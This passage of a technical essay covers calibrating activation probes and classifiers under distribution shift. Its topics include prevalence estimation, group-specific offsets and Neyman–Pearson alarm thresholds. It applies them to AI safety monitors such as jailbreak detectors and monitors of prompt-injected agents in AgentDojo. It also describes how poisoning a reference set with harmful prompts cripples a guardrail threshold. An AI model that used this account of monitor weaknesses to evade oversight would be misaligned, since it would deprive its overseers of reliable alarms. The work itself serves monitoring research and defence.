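| Calibration | Confusion matrix | EM | Incremental update |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.27 | 14.06 | 12.62 |
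| Temperature scaling | 5.03 | 9.53 | 7.57 |
| Temperature scaling with bias correction | 4.66 | 3.16 | 2.07 |
| Separate scale and bias for each class | 4.07 | 0.89 | 0.78 |

In this setting, the choice of calibration matters far more than the choice between EM and the incremental update. The confusion-matrix method is more accurate than both when the calibration has no bias correction. With a bias correction, the incremental update reduces EM's error by 12% to 34%, and by more when the shift is milder.

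The incremental method looks less suitable for a probe with rare positives, because it relies on the confident predictions being nearly all correct. In the running example, its rule would initially accept the most confident 93.3% of cases. At a true rate of 1%, about four in five of the accepted cases it labels positive would be false positives. Later corrections would remove much of this error, giving a final estimate of 1.3%. At a true rate of 0.1%, the final estimate would be 0.6%, and more traffic wouldn't bring it closer. EM has no such bias if the probabilities are right.

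Zhang and colleagues warn about using any of these estimates to correct a classifier. On test sets with extreme shifts, the correction slightly raised accuracy but considerably lowered the average recall across classes. Raising the threshold for a rare class involves the same trade-off, which is a reason to set thresholds by how serious each kind of error is instead of always choosing the most probable class.

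### When positives are rare

Sampling error is the main obstacle at low rates. These are the standard errors for the running example at a 1% rate, with 1,000 cases from deployment and error rates that the operator knows exactly:

| Method | Standard error, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Counting, threshold at a reported 0.5 | 0.96 |
| Counting, threshold at a reported 0.99 | 0.51 |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.45 |
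| Labelling all 1,000 cases | 0.31 |

With the default threshold, the error in the estimated rate is about as large as the rate itself, so an operator can't tell 1% from zero. False alarms cause most of the noise. Raising the threshold removes most of them, which nearly halves the error and makes counting almost as precise as maximum likelihood. Operators can use the higher threshold only for counting and leave the threshold for raising alarms where it is.

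More traffic reduces these errors, but not the error from the false-positive rate, which is also an estimate. If the operator measured that rate on 1,000 labelled negatives, its standard error is 0.79 points, which adds an error of 0.90 points to the estimated deployment rate. Reducing this added error to 0.1 points would take about 81,000 labelled negatives. With the threshold at 0.99, 1,000 negatives add an error of 0.22 points. An error in the true-positive rate matters much less because it affects only the few positives. If the operator measured that rate on 1,000 positives at the default threshold, it adds less than 0.01 points.

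At a 0.1% rate, an operator using the default threshold would need about four million unlabelled cases and about four million labelled negatives to estimate the rate to within a fifth of its value (one standard error), which is impractical. The probe would also have to flag deployment negatives at exactly the same rate as the labelled ones. If the true rate were 1% and the probe flagged 7.7% of deployment negatives instead of 6.7%, the formula would give 2.2%, more than double the true rate.

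Changes in the rate are also hard to detect. Lipton and colleagues show that under label shift, the distribution of predictions changes only if the class rates do, so an operator can in principle detect a change by watching the share of cases flagged. In the running example, however, a rise in the rate from 1% to 2% raises that share only from 7.55% to 8.41%. Saerens and colleagues devised a test that compares the likelihood of the scores before and after EM adjusts the rate. With 1,000 cases, it detected every change they tried and raised no false alarm in ten runs, but the smallest of these changes was from 50% to 40%.

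### Labelling a small sample

A few labels from deployment are worth a great deal of unlabelled traffic. They are worth even more if the operator uses the probe to decide which cases to label, and then weights the results to undo the selection. In the running example at a 1% rate, an operator could label 500 flagged cases and 500 unflagged ones, each chosen at random from its group. On average, 62 of the flagged cases would be positive. If none of the others were, the estimate would be

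7.55% × 62/500 + 92.45% × 0/500 = 0.94%

The standard error is 0.16 points, half the error from labelling 1,000 cases at random, so random sampling would need about 4,000 labels to match it. This method doesn't require label shift, a calibrated probe or a known false-positive rate. The operator only has to know how likely each case was to be chosen and give every case some chance of being chosen. If the probe gets worse, the estimate becomes less precise but not biased.

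The sample has to include unflagged cases, even though almost all of them are negative, because they are the only evidence about positives that the probe misses. Each one also represents many others, so a single positive among the 500 would raise the estimate by 0.18 percentage points, about a fifth of its value.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest, the image-sharing site, estimates the share of each day's views that went to content breaking a particular rule. Pinterest draws a daily sample in which an item's chance of selection is roughly proportional to its views multiplied by a risk score from an existing classifier. A language model labels the sample, and each item's weight in the estimate is its views divided by its chance of selection. Over a year of use,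 violations were 6 to 11 times more common in the sample than they would have been with sampling by views alone.

Choosing how strongly to favour high scores takes judgement. Dobi and colleagues simulated 300,000 items, of which 0.5% were violations, and drew samples of 10,000. Multiplying each item's chance of selection by its risk score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Squaring the score first narrowed it by roughly another 15%. When they used the fourth power, a fifth of the sample were violations, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score, because a few items with very low chances of selection and very large weights dominated each estimate. In another simulation, they made the risk score much worse at separating violations from other content. This widened the interval by 63%, but the bias stayed below 0.3% of the true rate.

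The labels themselves can be wrong, and here the arithmetic of rare positives returns. Suppose that 0.1% of views go to violations, and that the labeller catches 90% of them but also mislabels 0.1% of harmless content. The measured rate is

0.1% × 0.9 + 99.9% × 0.001 = 0.19%

This estimate is 90% too high, and about half of the measured violations are false positives. A labeller that missed half the violations but made no false positives would be closer, with an estimate of 0.05%, which is 50% too low. Dobi and colleagues therefore write their prompts to reduce false positives first, as long as the labeller still catches enough violations.

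One can also correct the measured rate by subtracting the labeller's false-positive rate and dividing by the difference between its true-positive and false-positive rates. Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen correction, and it is the same formula as for counting flags, with the labeller in place of the probe. It also needs a precise false-positive rate, and measuring a rate of 0.1% with a standard error of 0.02 percentage points takes about 25,000 checked negatives. Dobi and colleagues normally report the uncorrected rate unless the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate or the labeller's bias becomes large enough to be mistaken for a real trend.

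A false-positive rate of 0.1% is also hard to achieve. On a test set that experts labelled for one of Pinterest's rules, the majority vote of three language models had a false-positive rate 2.7 percentage points lower than a single trained reviewer's, so the reviewer's rate was at least 2.7%. Such test sets probably contain more borderline cases than ordinary traffic, which is why Dobi and colleagues measure the labeller's errors on cases drawn the same way as the daily sample.

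When a property is rare, the safeguard that takes the least work is to have a person check every case the model labels positive. There are few such cases, and removing the false positives leaves only the error from missed positives. In the example above, that would reduce the measured rate from 0.19% to 0.09%, which is within 10% of the true value.

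## When is changing the intercept not enough?

Adding the logit of the class rate to every score is correct only under label shift, when the cases within each class look the same in deployment as in training. In practice, a slightly weaker condition is enough. *Quantification Under Prior Probability Shift* (Vaz, Izbicki and Stern, 2018) requires only that the classifier's score have the same distribution within each class, so the inputs can change in ways that don't affect the score.

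A researcher who discards negatives at random from real traffic meets this condition automatically. Few probing datasets come about that way.

### How probing datasets break label shift

Synthetic training data is a common reason that changing the intercept is not enough. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) says that training data for monitoring probes is almost always synthetic, because labelled conversations are scarce for the properties people most want to monitor. Each property occurs in several kinds of conversation, and Checkervarty measured how well a probe trained on one kind worked on the others. Probes for high-stakes situations had an AUROC of 0.98 on machine-written conversations and 0.87 on real ones. Probes for whether a reply follows the user's instructions had AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.59, respectively. Probes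 trained on the test distribution reached about 0.98 for both properties.

A different class rate can't explain these losses, because AUROC doesn't depend on the class rate. The cases within each class must differ between kinds of conversation. A probe's scores therefore depend on the mix of conversations, which the researcher chooses in training and users determine in deployment.

Hand-picked negatives cause a similar problem. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. One detector was a logistic-regression probe trained on 800 malicious and 800 harmless prompts. The harmless ones came from public datasets, including Dolly, a collection of written instructions. They set the threshold to flag 5% of 200 other Dolly prompts, then measured how often the probe flagged harmless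 prompts from two collections of real chatbot traffic:

| Model | Flagged in ToxicChat | Flagged in WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 19.8% | 23.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 12.4% | 17.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 16.6% | 25.6% |
| Vicuna-7B | 16.4% | 15.2% |

With only 200 prompts for setting the threshold, chance could raise the false-positive rate from 5% to about 9%, but all eight rates are higher than that. The class rate can't explain the increase, because every prompt in the comparison is a negative. In the running example, where scores have a standard deviation of 3, the false-positive rate would rise from 5% to 19.8% if every negative scored 2.4 higher. That shift is about half the full correction for a 1% class rate.

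The positives can change too. On Llama-3, the same probe had an average AUROC of 0.938 across twelve families of jailbreak but only 0.586 on one family that adds an adversarial suffix to the request. If attackers switch to that family, the positives' scores fall even if the attack rate stays the same.

High accuracy on balanced data doesn't prevent these problems. *Probing the Probes* (2025) shows that linear probes trained on balanced sets often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on features that correlate with a concept but aren't necessary for it. If such a feature becomes more common among negative examples, the scores of those examples rise.

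### Classes balanced within groups

Balancing within groups also violates the label shift assumption, but in a way that is easier to correct. Researchers match positives and negatives on topic, polarity or length so that a probe can't use these features as a shortcut, but in real traffic the same features may be useful evidence. Questions about liver metastases, for example, are presumably urgent more often than questions about parking. A training set with equal numbers of urgent and ordinary queries on every topic removes that information.

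Suppose that the classes are balanced within every group g, and that the activations h reveal which group a case belongs to. The training odds for the case are then

training odds = 1 × likelihood ratio of h within group g

If the class rate within that group is r_g in deployment, the deployment odds are

deployment odds = [r_g/(1 − r_g)] × likelihood ratio of h within group g

Dividing one by the other and taking logarithms gives

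deployment logit = training logit + logit(r_g)

So each group needs its own offset. If the training data were not balanced within the group, the logit of the group's training rate has to be subtracted as well. Here is an example with two topics:

| | Topic A | Topic B | All traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of traffic | 10% | 90% | 100% |
| Class rate | 9.1% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Offset | −2.30 | −6.91 | −4.60 |
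| Probability for a reported 0.9 | 47% | 0.9% | 8.3% |

The single correction gives 8.3% for both topics, which is far too low for A and far too high for B. The average across all traffic can still look reasonable, so checking it may not reveal the problem.

The label shift assumption fails here because the mix of topics within each class changes. If the training set had equal numbers of cases on each topic, half its positives were about A. In deployment, 91% of positives are about A, compared with 9% of negatives. The likelihood ratio for the positive class is therefore about 10 when a case is about A and about 1/10 when it is about B. Each topic's group offset is the ordinary offset plus the logarithm of that topic's ratio.

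One offset is inadequate here because of the matching. If the researcher had instead balanced the data by discarding negatives at random, the topic would have remained informative. A well-fitted probe would output 98.9% for the case about A and 47% for the otherwise equivalent case about B. Subtracting 4.60 from both logits would correct these to 47% and 0.9%.

The group offsets also improve decisions. Suppose scores within each topic follow the running example's distributions, and a miss is as bad as 20 false alarms. With the single correction, the threshold on the raw score is 1.60 for both topics, and the probe misses 167 positives and raises 2,080 false alarms per 100,000 cases. With group offsets, the thresholds are −0.69 for A and 3.91 for B, and the probe misses 76 positives and raises about 1,160 false alarms. The total loss, measured in false alarms, falls from 5,400 to about 2,700.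 Both kinds of error become less common because the thresholds now reflect the evidence that matching had removed.

### What the group offset assumes

*A generalized approach to label shift* (Teisseyre and Mielniczuk, 2025) proves the corresponding formula for any number of classes. The formula requires that the remaining features keep their distribution given both the class and the group. In the example, positives within each topic must look the same in training and deployment, and so must negatives. The share of traffic on each topic can change freely, because the formula uses only the class rates within topics.

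This is a weaker assumption than label shift across all traffic, but it can still fail. Machine-written queries about liver metastases may differ from real ones even after the researcher matches the topics. The probe also has to be calibrated within each group on balanced data, which calibration across the whole training set doesn't guarantee. Suppose that when the probe reports 0.9, the true probability is 95% for topic A and 85% for topic B, so 0.9 is right on average if the topics are equally common. After the group offsets, the correct probabilities are 66% for A and 0.6% for B, instead of the 47% and 0.9% calculated from the reported 0.9.

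Class rates can also change within groups while the overall rate stays the same. In an example from Teisseyre and Mielniczuk, a disease affects 40% of older people and 20% of younger people in the training population, but 50% and 10% in the target population. If the two age groups are equally large, the overall rate is 30% in both populations, so a correction based on the overall rate changes nothing. A patient whose probability of disease is 50% under the training rates should have a corrected probability of 60% if older and 31% if younger.

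Epidemiologists face the same problem when they match each patient to healthy people of the same age, for example. *Sparse conditional logistic regression for analyzing large-scale matched data from epidemiological studies* gives every matched set its own intercept, then removes these intercepts by conditioning on each set containing exactly one patient. As with any case-control sample, researchers can then estimate how risk factors change the odds, but they need outside data to estimate anyone's absolute risk. Ten Haaf and Steyerberg (2016), in *Methods for individualized assessment of absolute risk in case-control studies*, discuss a lung cancer model from Montreal whose developers used the city's population data to weight the healthy participants by age and sex.

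For a probe, the outside information is the class rate in each group. Precisely measuring a rate as low as topic B's takes a lot of labelling, but a rough estimate may be good enough. If the estimate is off by a factor of two, the logit changes by 0.69, while the single correction is off by 2.3 for both topics.

With many groups, or a continuous feature such as length, an operator can model the rate as a smooth function of the feature. Teisseyre and Mielniczuk do this with a logistic regression, which they fit to unlabelled cases using a version of the EM algorithm. In their tests on artificial data and hospital records, this method had higher balanced accuracy than methods that assume label shift, especially when the rates within groups changed but the overall rate did not. The operator still has to identify the right groups. *Sparse joint shift in multinomial classification* (2023) covers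 the broader case where the class and some of the features change together.

### A probe on a new benchmark

*Have I Seen Enough?* (Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin, 2026) reports a rare measurement of what happens to a probe's probabilities when both the dataset and the class rate change. The researchers studied models that answer questions about video as it arrives. When asked which object a person will pick up, such a model may answer confidently before the person has touched anything. The researchers therefore trained probes to predict whether the video shown so far contains the evidence needed to answer the question.

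Their labels are based on when the evidence appears, regardless of whether the model answers correctly. For the transfer test, they trained an L2-penalised logistic regression on 3,059 16-second windows from 693 videos. A window was positive, or "ready", if it contained at least one annotated piece of evidence, which 68.8% did. On held-out videos from the same dataset, the AUROC was 0.783.

They then applied the probe unchanged to OVO-Bench, a separate benchmark with its own tasks and labels, where only 13.1% of the 3,913 labelled windows were positive. The AUROC was 0.748, about 90% of the 0.832 for a probe trained on OVO-Bench itself. But the probabilities were almost useless. The mean score was 0.94, and the probe classified 99.3% of windows as ready, with an accuracy of 13.8%.

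These figures imply that the probe flagged all 511 positives and all but 28 of the 3,402 negatives. The expected calibration error was 0.808, exactly the difference between the mean score and the class rate, so the probe must have overestimated or matched the observed frequency in every bin.

Ben-Ami and colleagues next refitted the intercept on eight labelled videos from the benchmark, keeping the direction, the layer and the standardisation of the activations fixed. They repeated this with 200 random selections of videos and tested on the rest. These are the average accuracies on OVO-Bench and three other datasets:

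| Test set | Share ready | Original intercept | Refitted intercept | Always "not ready" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OVO-Bench | 13.1% | 0.138 | 0.865 | 0.869 |
| Fine-grained Action | 27.3% | 0.576 | 0.728 | 0.727 |
| NExT-GQA | 19.7% | 0.674 | 0.801 | 0.803 |
| ActivityNet | 18.5% | 0.472 | 0.810 | 0.815 |

The refit raises accuracy on OVO-Bench from 0.138 to 0.865, but a rule that always answers "not ready" scores 0.869. The probe's AUROC of 0.75 shows that it can partly distinguish ready windows from the rest. But with that AUROC and only 13% positives, very few windows are more likely than not to be ready, so the most accurate threshold flags almost none. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of the probe's usefulness here. The refit does prevent a serious failure, since a system using the original threshold would answer almost immediately every time.

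### Was it only the class rate?

Ben-Ami and colleagues' comparison doesn't separate the effect of base rates from the effect of changes in the inputs, though they call the gain from refitting "entirely a base-rate effect". On the seven datasets with 13% to 29% positives, refitting on eight videos closed 93% of the gap to the best possible threshold. On the five balanced datasets, there was hardly any gap to close, and refitting made accuracy slightly worse. But the balanced datasets were also the ones used for probing, so their inputs had probably changed less too.

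The change in class rate can't fully explain the mean score on OVO-Bench. On its training data, a logistic regression with a fitted intercept has a mean output equal to the share of positives, here about 0.69, and the mean is higher for positives than for negatives. If only the class rate had changed (label shift), reducing the share of positives from 68.8% to 13.1% would have lowered the mean score. It rose to 0.94 instead, so the scores within the classes must also have changed.

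The negatives' average score must have risen from less than 0.69 in the training data to at least 0.93 on OVO-Bench. A lower average could not produce the observed overall mean, even if every positive had scored 1. If the training scores were roughly normal on the logit scale, label shift alone would have given a mean score of about 0.56 on OVO-Bench, with 61% of windows flagged and an accuracy of about 0.50. The observed accuracy was much lower, at 0.138.

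The full correction for the class rate would also have been too small. Correcting from a rate of 68.8% to 13.1% requires an offset of −2.69, which lowers a score of 0.9 to 0.38. The probe scored 3,093 of the 3,913 windows above 0.9. Those windows would all stay above 0.38 after the correction, so the average across all windows would be above 0.30, more than twice the true rate.

Several things could have raised the scores. The videos and questions were different, and OVO-Bench has its own definition of readiness, so some windows it labels negative might have been positive under the original definition. The probe also standardised the new activations with means and standard deviations from the old dataset, which can shift every score at once. The published figures don't show how much each contributed.

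### Why refitting the intercept can't separate the causes

Suppose that the new dataset adds a constant c to every score, whatever the class. Let t be the training rate and r the new rate. If the probe was calibrated before, the correct logit for a new score s is

s − c + logit(r) − logit(t)

Refitting the intercept adds a single number to s, which in a large sample converges on

b = logit(r) − logit(t) − c

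Changing the intercept corrects for a change in the class rate and a rise in the scores at once. An offset of −5 could come from either one alone or from any combination of the two, and the improvement in accuracy is the same in each case.

The labels used for the refit also give an estimate of r, so they can be used to separate the causes. Subtracting b from logit(r) − logit(t) leaves c. Under the same normal approximation as before, the total offset needed for the OVO-Bench scores was about −5.6, with −2.7 from the class rate and −2.9 from the movement of the scores. An operator who attributed the whole offset to the class rate would conclude that fewer than 1% of windows were ready, when the true share was 13%.

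If only the class rate changes later, the operator can update the offset by arithmetic. If the source of the cases changes, c may change too, and finding its new value takes more labels. Changing the constant may not be enough, since the scores of positives and negatives can move by different amounts or spread out. The operator then needs to fit a new slope as well, or train a new probe.

Estimates of the class rate from unlabelled scores are also unreliable here. If the training scores were roughly normal, the probe flagged about 90% of positives and 57% of negatives in the original data. The formula that estimates the class rate from the share of examples flagged would then give about 130% on OVO-Bench. Maximum likelihood would probably give 100%.

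### Checking the scores against a mixture

An estimated class rate of 130% is evidence that the label-shift assumption has failed. Under label shift, the share of examples flagged must lie between the false-positive and true-positive rates at every threshold, apart from sampling error. A share outside that range means the scores have changed within at least one class.

Vaz and colleagues extend this check to all thresholds at once. If label shift holds, some mixture of the score distributions of the two labelled classes must match the deployment distribution. They find the closest mixture, measuring distance by, for example, the largest gap between the cumulative distributions. They then simulate datasets in which label shift holds to see how large a distance chance would produce. The test needs labelled scores from held-out data but only unlabelled scores from deployment.

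Suppose the deployment rate in the running example is 1% and every negative scores 1 higher than before. The best-fitting mixture contains about 13% positives, so the estimated rate is far too high. The mixture's cumulative distribution still differs from that of the deployment scores by about 7 percentage points, a gap you could detect with a few thousand scores from each source.

A good fit doesn't prove that label shift holds. Vaz and colleagues give an example in which the negatives in deployment have the same score distribution as the training positives, so a mixture of 100% positives fits perfectly, whatever the true rate. Similarly, if 1% of traffic is positive, and 2% of the negatives are hard cases that score exactly like positives, a mixture with 3% positives fits perfectly, and the estimated rate is three times the true rate. No test on unlabelled scores can detect this. The hard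 negatives also lower precision.

The test Lipton and colleagues use to detect a changed class rate doesn't help here because it assumes label shift. A stable AUROC isn't much reassurance either. Tasche points out in his work on recalibration that a changed AUROC rules out label shift, but adding a constant to every score leaves AUROC the same. On OVO-Bench, nearly every negative was above the threshold, yet there was no clear sign of a problem in the AUROC. Its 95% interval, 0.689 to 0.799, included the original 0.783.

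### Comparing known negatives

The most direct check is to compare the scores of known negatives from the two populations. Tehabsim and colleagues' false-positive rates are such a comparison at one threshold. Comparing medians and upper percentiles would also show whether all the scores have moved or only some of them. The upper percentiles matter most for false alarms.

When positives are rare, a rough version of this check needs no labels, because nearly all traffic is negative. In the running example at a 1% rate, the median score across all traffic is only 0.04 higher than the median among negatives. If the traffic's median is one point higher than the held-out negatives' median, the positives in the traffic can't account for the gap. Checking the upper percentiles still requires labels, because positives, though rare, make up a large share of the highest scores.

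Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2022) provide a formal test in *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* that can be used when some deployment cases have labels. The method trains a classifier to tell the training and deployment data apart and uses it to measure how much they differ. It then shuffles the tags that mark which dataset each case came from, separately among positives and among negatives, and measures the difference again. If each class has the same distribution in both datasets, the real tags should give a difference no larger than shuffled tags usually give.

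The method also splits the total difference into two parts that add up:

total change = change in the class rate + change within the classes

Each term in the split is a KL divergence. The split can be used to test whether label shift holds, which refitting the intercept does not do. Testing a probe's scores this way requires far fewer cases than comparing thousands of activations. But if the deployment sample contains only ten positives, the test has little power to detect changes among them, so a non-significant result is weak evidence that label shift holds.

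### Factorizable joint shift

A wider model than label shift allows both the class rate and the mix of inputs to change. *Domain Adaptation with Factorizable Joint Shift* (2022) proposed it for situations in which the sampling of both inputs and labels is biased. For activations h and class y, the model assumes that

deployment density / training density = u(h) × v(y)

The function u depends only on the activations and v only on the class. The shift is a label shift if u is constant and a covariate shift if v is constant. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (Tasche, 2026) extends an earlier result that every shift of this kind is equivalent to a label shift followed by a covariate shift.

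For a given case, u(h) multiplies the probability of both classes equally, so it cancels from the odds:

deployment odds = [v(positive)/v(negative)] × training odds

The correction is still a constant on the logit scale. When applied to the probe's score instead of its activations, the model covers exactly the changes that a new intercept can fix. Unlike under label shift, the class rates don't determine the constant, because u can change them too.

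Suppose an operator puts a keyword filter in front of a balanced probe. The original traffic is 1% positive, and the filter passes 80% of positives and 10% of negatives, so 7.5% of the messages that reach the probe are positive. The filter depends only on the message, so it doesn't change the probability that a given message is positive. If the probe already takes full account of the keywords, the right offset is still logit(1%), or −4.60, and a reported 0.9 corresponds to a probability of 8.3%.

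An operator who measured the 7.5% rate and used it in the label-shift formula would get 42%. That counts the keywords twice, once in the probe's score and again in the class rate. Choosing a constant so that the average corrected probability equals 7.5% would give the right offset of −4.60. This works only if the probe's score already contains all the evidence the filter uses. If the probe ignores the keywords, passing the filter is new information, and the right offset is higher.

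Factorizable joint shift is therefore no harder to correct for than label shift when the class rate is known, but much harder when it isn't. Tasche proved in his earlier paper on the subject that unlabelled deployment data don't identify the shift without further assumptions. For almost any proposed class rate, some constant makes the average corrected probability equal to that rate, and the function u can account for any remaining mismatch in the inputs. For instance, the OVO-Bench scores would be compatible with a rate of 94%, if only the mix of inputs had changed, or with 13%.

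*Domain Adaptation with Factorizable Joint Shift* trains two neural networks to estimate u and v. In the unsupervised version, the networks are trained to make the training inputs match the deployment inputs. Many pairs of u and v can do this equally well, so Tasche advises caution about using the method.

Tasche (2026) examines one assumption that narrows the choice. It requires u to average 1 within each training class, so that the change in the mix of inputs doesn't alter the class rate. The EM algorithm of Saerens and colleagues can then supply the rate, and u accounts for any remaining difference between the predicted and observed inputs. The keyword filter violates this assumption because it passes positives eight times as often as negatives. An exact match isn't always possible either. On OVO-Bench, EM would probably reach a rate of 100% and the match would fail.

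Factorizable joint shift also can't describe the example with two topics, because one topic needs an offset of −2.30 and the other needs −6.91. An operator who suspects such differences has to label some cases from each group, even if the average probability across all traffic already matches the known rate.

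## How can an alarm threshold be set without trusting the probabilities?

An operator can set the threshold by deciding what share of negatives may trigger false alarms, instead of correcting the probabilities. If that share is 1%, the threshold is the score that only 1% of negatives exceed, which the operator finds by ranking the scores of negatives from deployment. This doesn't require the class rate, because the false-positive rate depends only on negatives. It doesn't require calibrated probabilities either. If every logit is twice as large as it should be, the threshold doubles too, and the probe flags the same cases.

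Statisticians call this the Neyman–Pearson criterion. *A Framework for Characterization of Optimal Decision Rules in Hypothesis-Testing Problems* explains that the criterion treats the class rates as unknown and selects the rule that detects the most positives while keeping the false-positive rate within the budget. The best rule flags a case when its likelihood ratio is above some cut-off. A threshold on the probe's score is the best rule that uses only that score, provided that higher scores have higher likelihood ratios.

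### How many negatives it takes

A threshold set so that 5% of a sample of negatives exceed it is about as likely to be too low as too high, so the true false-positive rate is often above 5%. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, tried this method on 1,000 simulated datasets, each with about 500 negatives. The true rate was at most 5% in only about half of them. Cross-validation did no better.

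An operator who wants to be 95% sure of staying within the budget has to choose a higher threshold. Suppose it is the highest score among n negatives, and the probe flags only cases that score above it. The true false-positive rate then exceeds the budget α only if none of the n negatives came from the top α of the distribution. Each negative misses that region with probability 1 − α, so all of them miss it with probability (1 − α)ⁿ. This is at most 5% when

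n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − α)

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Xueping Gao's study of activation monitors, uses this formula to decide whether a threshold can be set at all. For a 5% budget, the formula gives 59 negatives.

The minimum is expensive in another way, because the highest of n scores is usually stricter than it needs to be. On average, its false-positive rate is only 1/(n + 1). The table shows what this costs in the running example, the idealised probe with an AUROC of 0.983:

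| Budget | Minimum negatives | Average false-positive rate with the minimum | Positives caught at that rate | Positives caught using the whole budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 1.7% | 81% | 91% |
| 1% | 299 | 0.33% | 61% | 75% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 0.033% | 34% | 46% |

With more negatives, the operator can use a lower-ranked negative score as the threshold. The r-th highest score is safe if there is at most a 5% chance that fewer than r of the n negatives fall in the top fraction α of the negative score distribution, where α is the false-alarm budget. For a 5% budget, the operator needs at least 93 negatives to use the second-highest score and 124 to use the third-highest.

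These guarantees don't depend on the shape of the score distribution, but the negatives must be drawn independently from the deployment population and not used to train the probe. The minimum sample size applies only to these held-out negatives, and *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) notes that controlling false positives this way doesn't require a training set of any particular size.

A weaker guarantee needs fewer cases. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compares thresholds that keep the false-alarm rate within the budget with high confidence and thresholds that do so only on average over possible calibration sets. For a 5% budget, the average guarantee needs only 19 negatives. But if the threshold is the highest of those 19 scores, the true false-alarm rate will exceed 5% for 38% of calibration sets. An operator who sets the threshold once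 and leaves it for a year will probably want the stronger guarantee.

### Finding negatives in live traffic

Treating unlabelled traffic as if it were all negative sets the threshold too high, even when positives are rare, because the few positives collect at the top of the ranking, where the threshold is. In the running example at a 1% class rate, the score that 1% of all traffic exceeds has a false-positive rate of only 0.37%, and the probe catches 63% of positives instead of the 75% it would catch at a 1% false-positive rate. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) addresses the same problem in mislabelled calibration data, where the standard rule is too cautious, and proposes a correction that picks a lower-ranked score.

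An attacker can make this much worse by adding harmful prompts to the reference set. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) studied probes that flag harmful prompts. They replaced ten of the 1,000 benign prompts in a reference set with the highest-scoring harmful ones. A 1% threshold taken from that set then caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

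The operator can set the threshold by labelling a few cases, since only the top of the ranking matters. They can draw 1,000 random cases and label them from the highest score down until they have found enough negatives. For a 1% budget with 95% confidence, the threshold is the score of the fifth-highest-scoring negative. In the running example at a 1% class rate, about seven positives score above it, so the operator needs about a dozen labels.

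However, the threshold has to be set on real traffic. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for a 5% false-positive rate on a collection of written instructions, and their probes then flagged 12% to 26% of harmless prompts in real chats.

### What counts as one case

A monitor that reads every step of an agent's work has many chances to raise a false alarm. If it flags 5% of harmless steps, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten steps is

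1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%

If each step has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm over twenty steps is 64%. Steps in one conversation are rarely independent, though. Gao points out that the rate over ten steps could range from 5%, if the same conversations always trigger every alarm, to 50%, if no conversation triggers more than one. Raghav's leak probe falls between independence and complete overlap, since it flagged 59% of conversations without a leak at least once, compared with the roughly 73% expected if calls were independent.

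If an alarm stops the whole conversation, the false-alarm budget should apply to conversations. Schirmer and colleagues calibrate their monitors on whole sequences for this reason. The operator takes the highest score in each harmless conversation and ranks those maxima. The minimum sample is then 59 harmless conversations, however many calls they contain.

Limiting false alarms per conversation rather than per call requires a higher threshold. If each conversation in the running example had ten independent calls, keeping false alarms to 5% of conversations would mean flagging only 0.5% of harmless calls. The probe would then catch 67% of positive calls, compared with 91% if it could flag 5% of harmless calls.

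### A test on hijacked agents

Gao applied these rules to AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent reads documents and messages that contain an attacker's instructions. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B and attempted each case ten times. The monitors scored each attempt just after the agent read the planted instructions, to predict whether the agent would carry them out.

The thresholds came from the highest-scoring safe attempt in each of 100 calibration cases, using the second-highest of these maxima for a 5% budget and the fifth-highest for 10%. In the test set, 75 cases had at least one safe attempt and 38 had at least one hijacked attempt (31 cases had both). These are the numbers of cases in which each monitor raised a false alarm or detected a hijacked attempt:

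| Monitor reads | False alarms at 5% | Detected at 5% | False alarms at 10% | Detected at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text and predictions from a larger model | 2 of 75 | 2 of 38 | 15 of 75 | 22 of 38 |
| Activations at the last token | 0 of 75 | 2 of 38 | 14 of 75 | 20 of 38 |
| Text, predictions and last-token activations | 0 of 75 | 1 of 38 | 15 of 75 | 22 of 38 |
| Activations averaged over the request | 0 of 75 | 0 of 38 | 0 of 75 | 4 of 38 |

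The monitor in the last row had an AUROC of 0.92 when comparing individual attempts, but at the 5% setting it detected none of the 38 positive cases. The threshold depends on the safe attempts that look most suspicious, which have little effect on AUROC. Gao had planned for at least 40 positive cases and classes the evidence as insufficient, but two more cases would hardly have changed this monitor's result. With 38 cases, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate has an upper limit of about 9%.

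The other three monitors had the opposite problem at the 10% setting, with false-alarm rates of 18.7% to 20.0%. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same population, the expected rate would have been about 5%, and Gao calculates that the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been only 0.17%. So the test cases must have differed from the calibration cases. The 95% confidence level accounts for sampling error but not for a change in the negatives.

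The false alarms were also unevenly spread. At the 5% setting, both of the text monitor's false alarms came from tasks set in a Slack workspace, where its false alarm rate was 14.3%, compared with 2.7% overall. An overall limit on false alarms doesn't guarantee the same limit for each group of users.

Gao's other tests also show the effect of sample size. McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes conversations provided 69 calibration negatives, so the threshold for a 5% false-alarm budget had to be the highest score among them. The best monitor raised false alarms on only 0.7% of negatives, leaving part of the budget unused because the sample was small. For predicting whether a model would refuse a request, there were 372 negatives, so the threshold could be the twelfth-highest score. The false-alarm rate was 2.4% and the detection rate 72%. A test with web-browsing agents had only 23 negatives,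 too few even for a 10% budget, and Gao set no threshold. A monitor without a threshold raises no false alarms, so readers could easily mistake its entry in a results table for a success.

### Google DeepMind's weights

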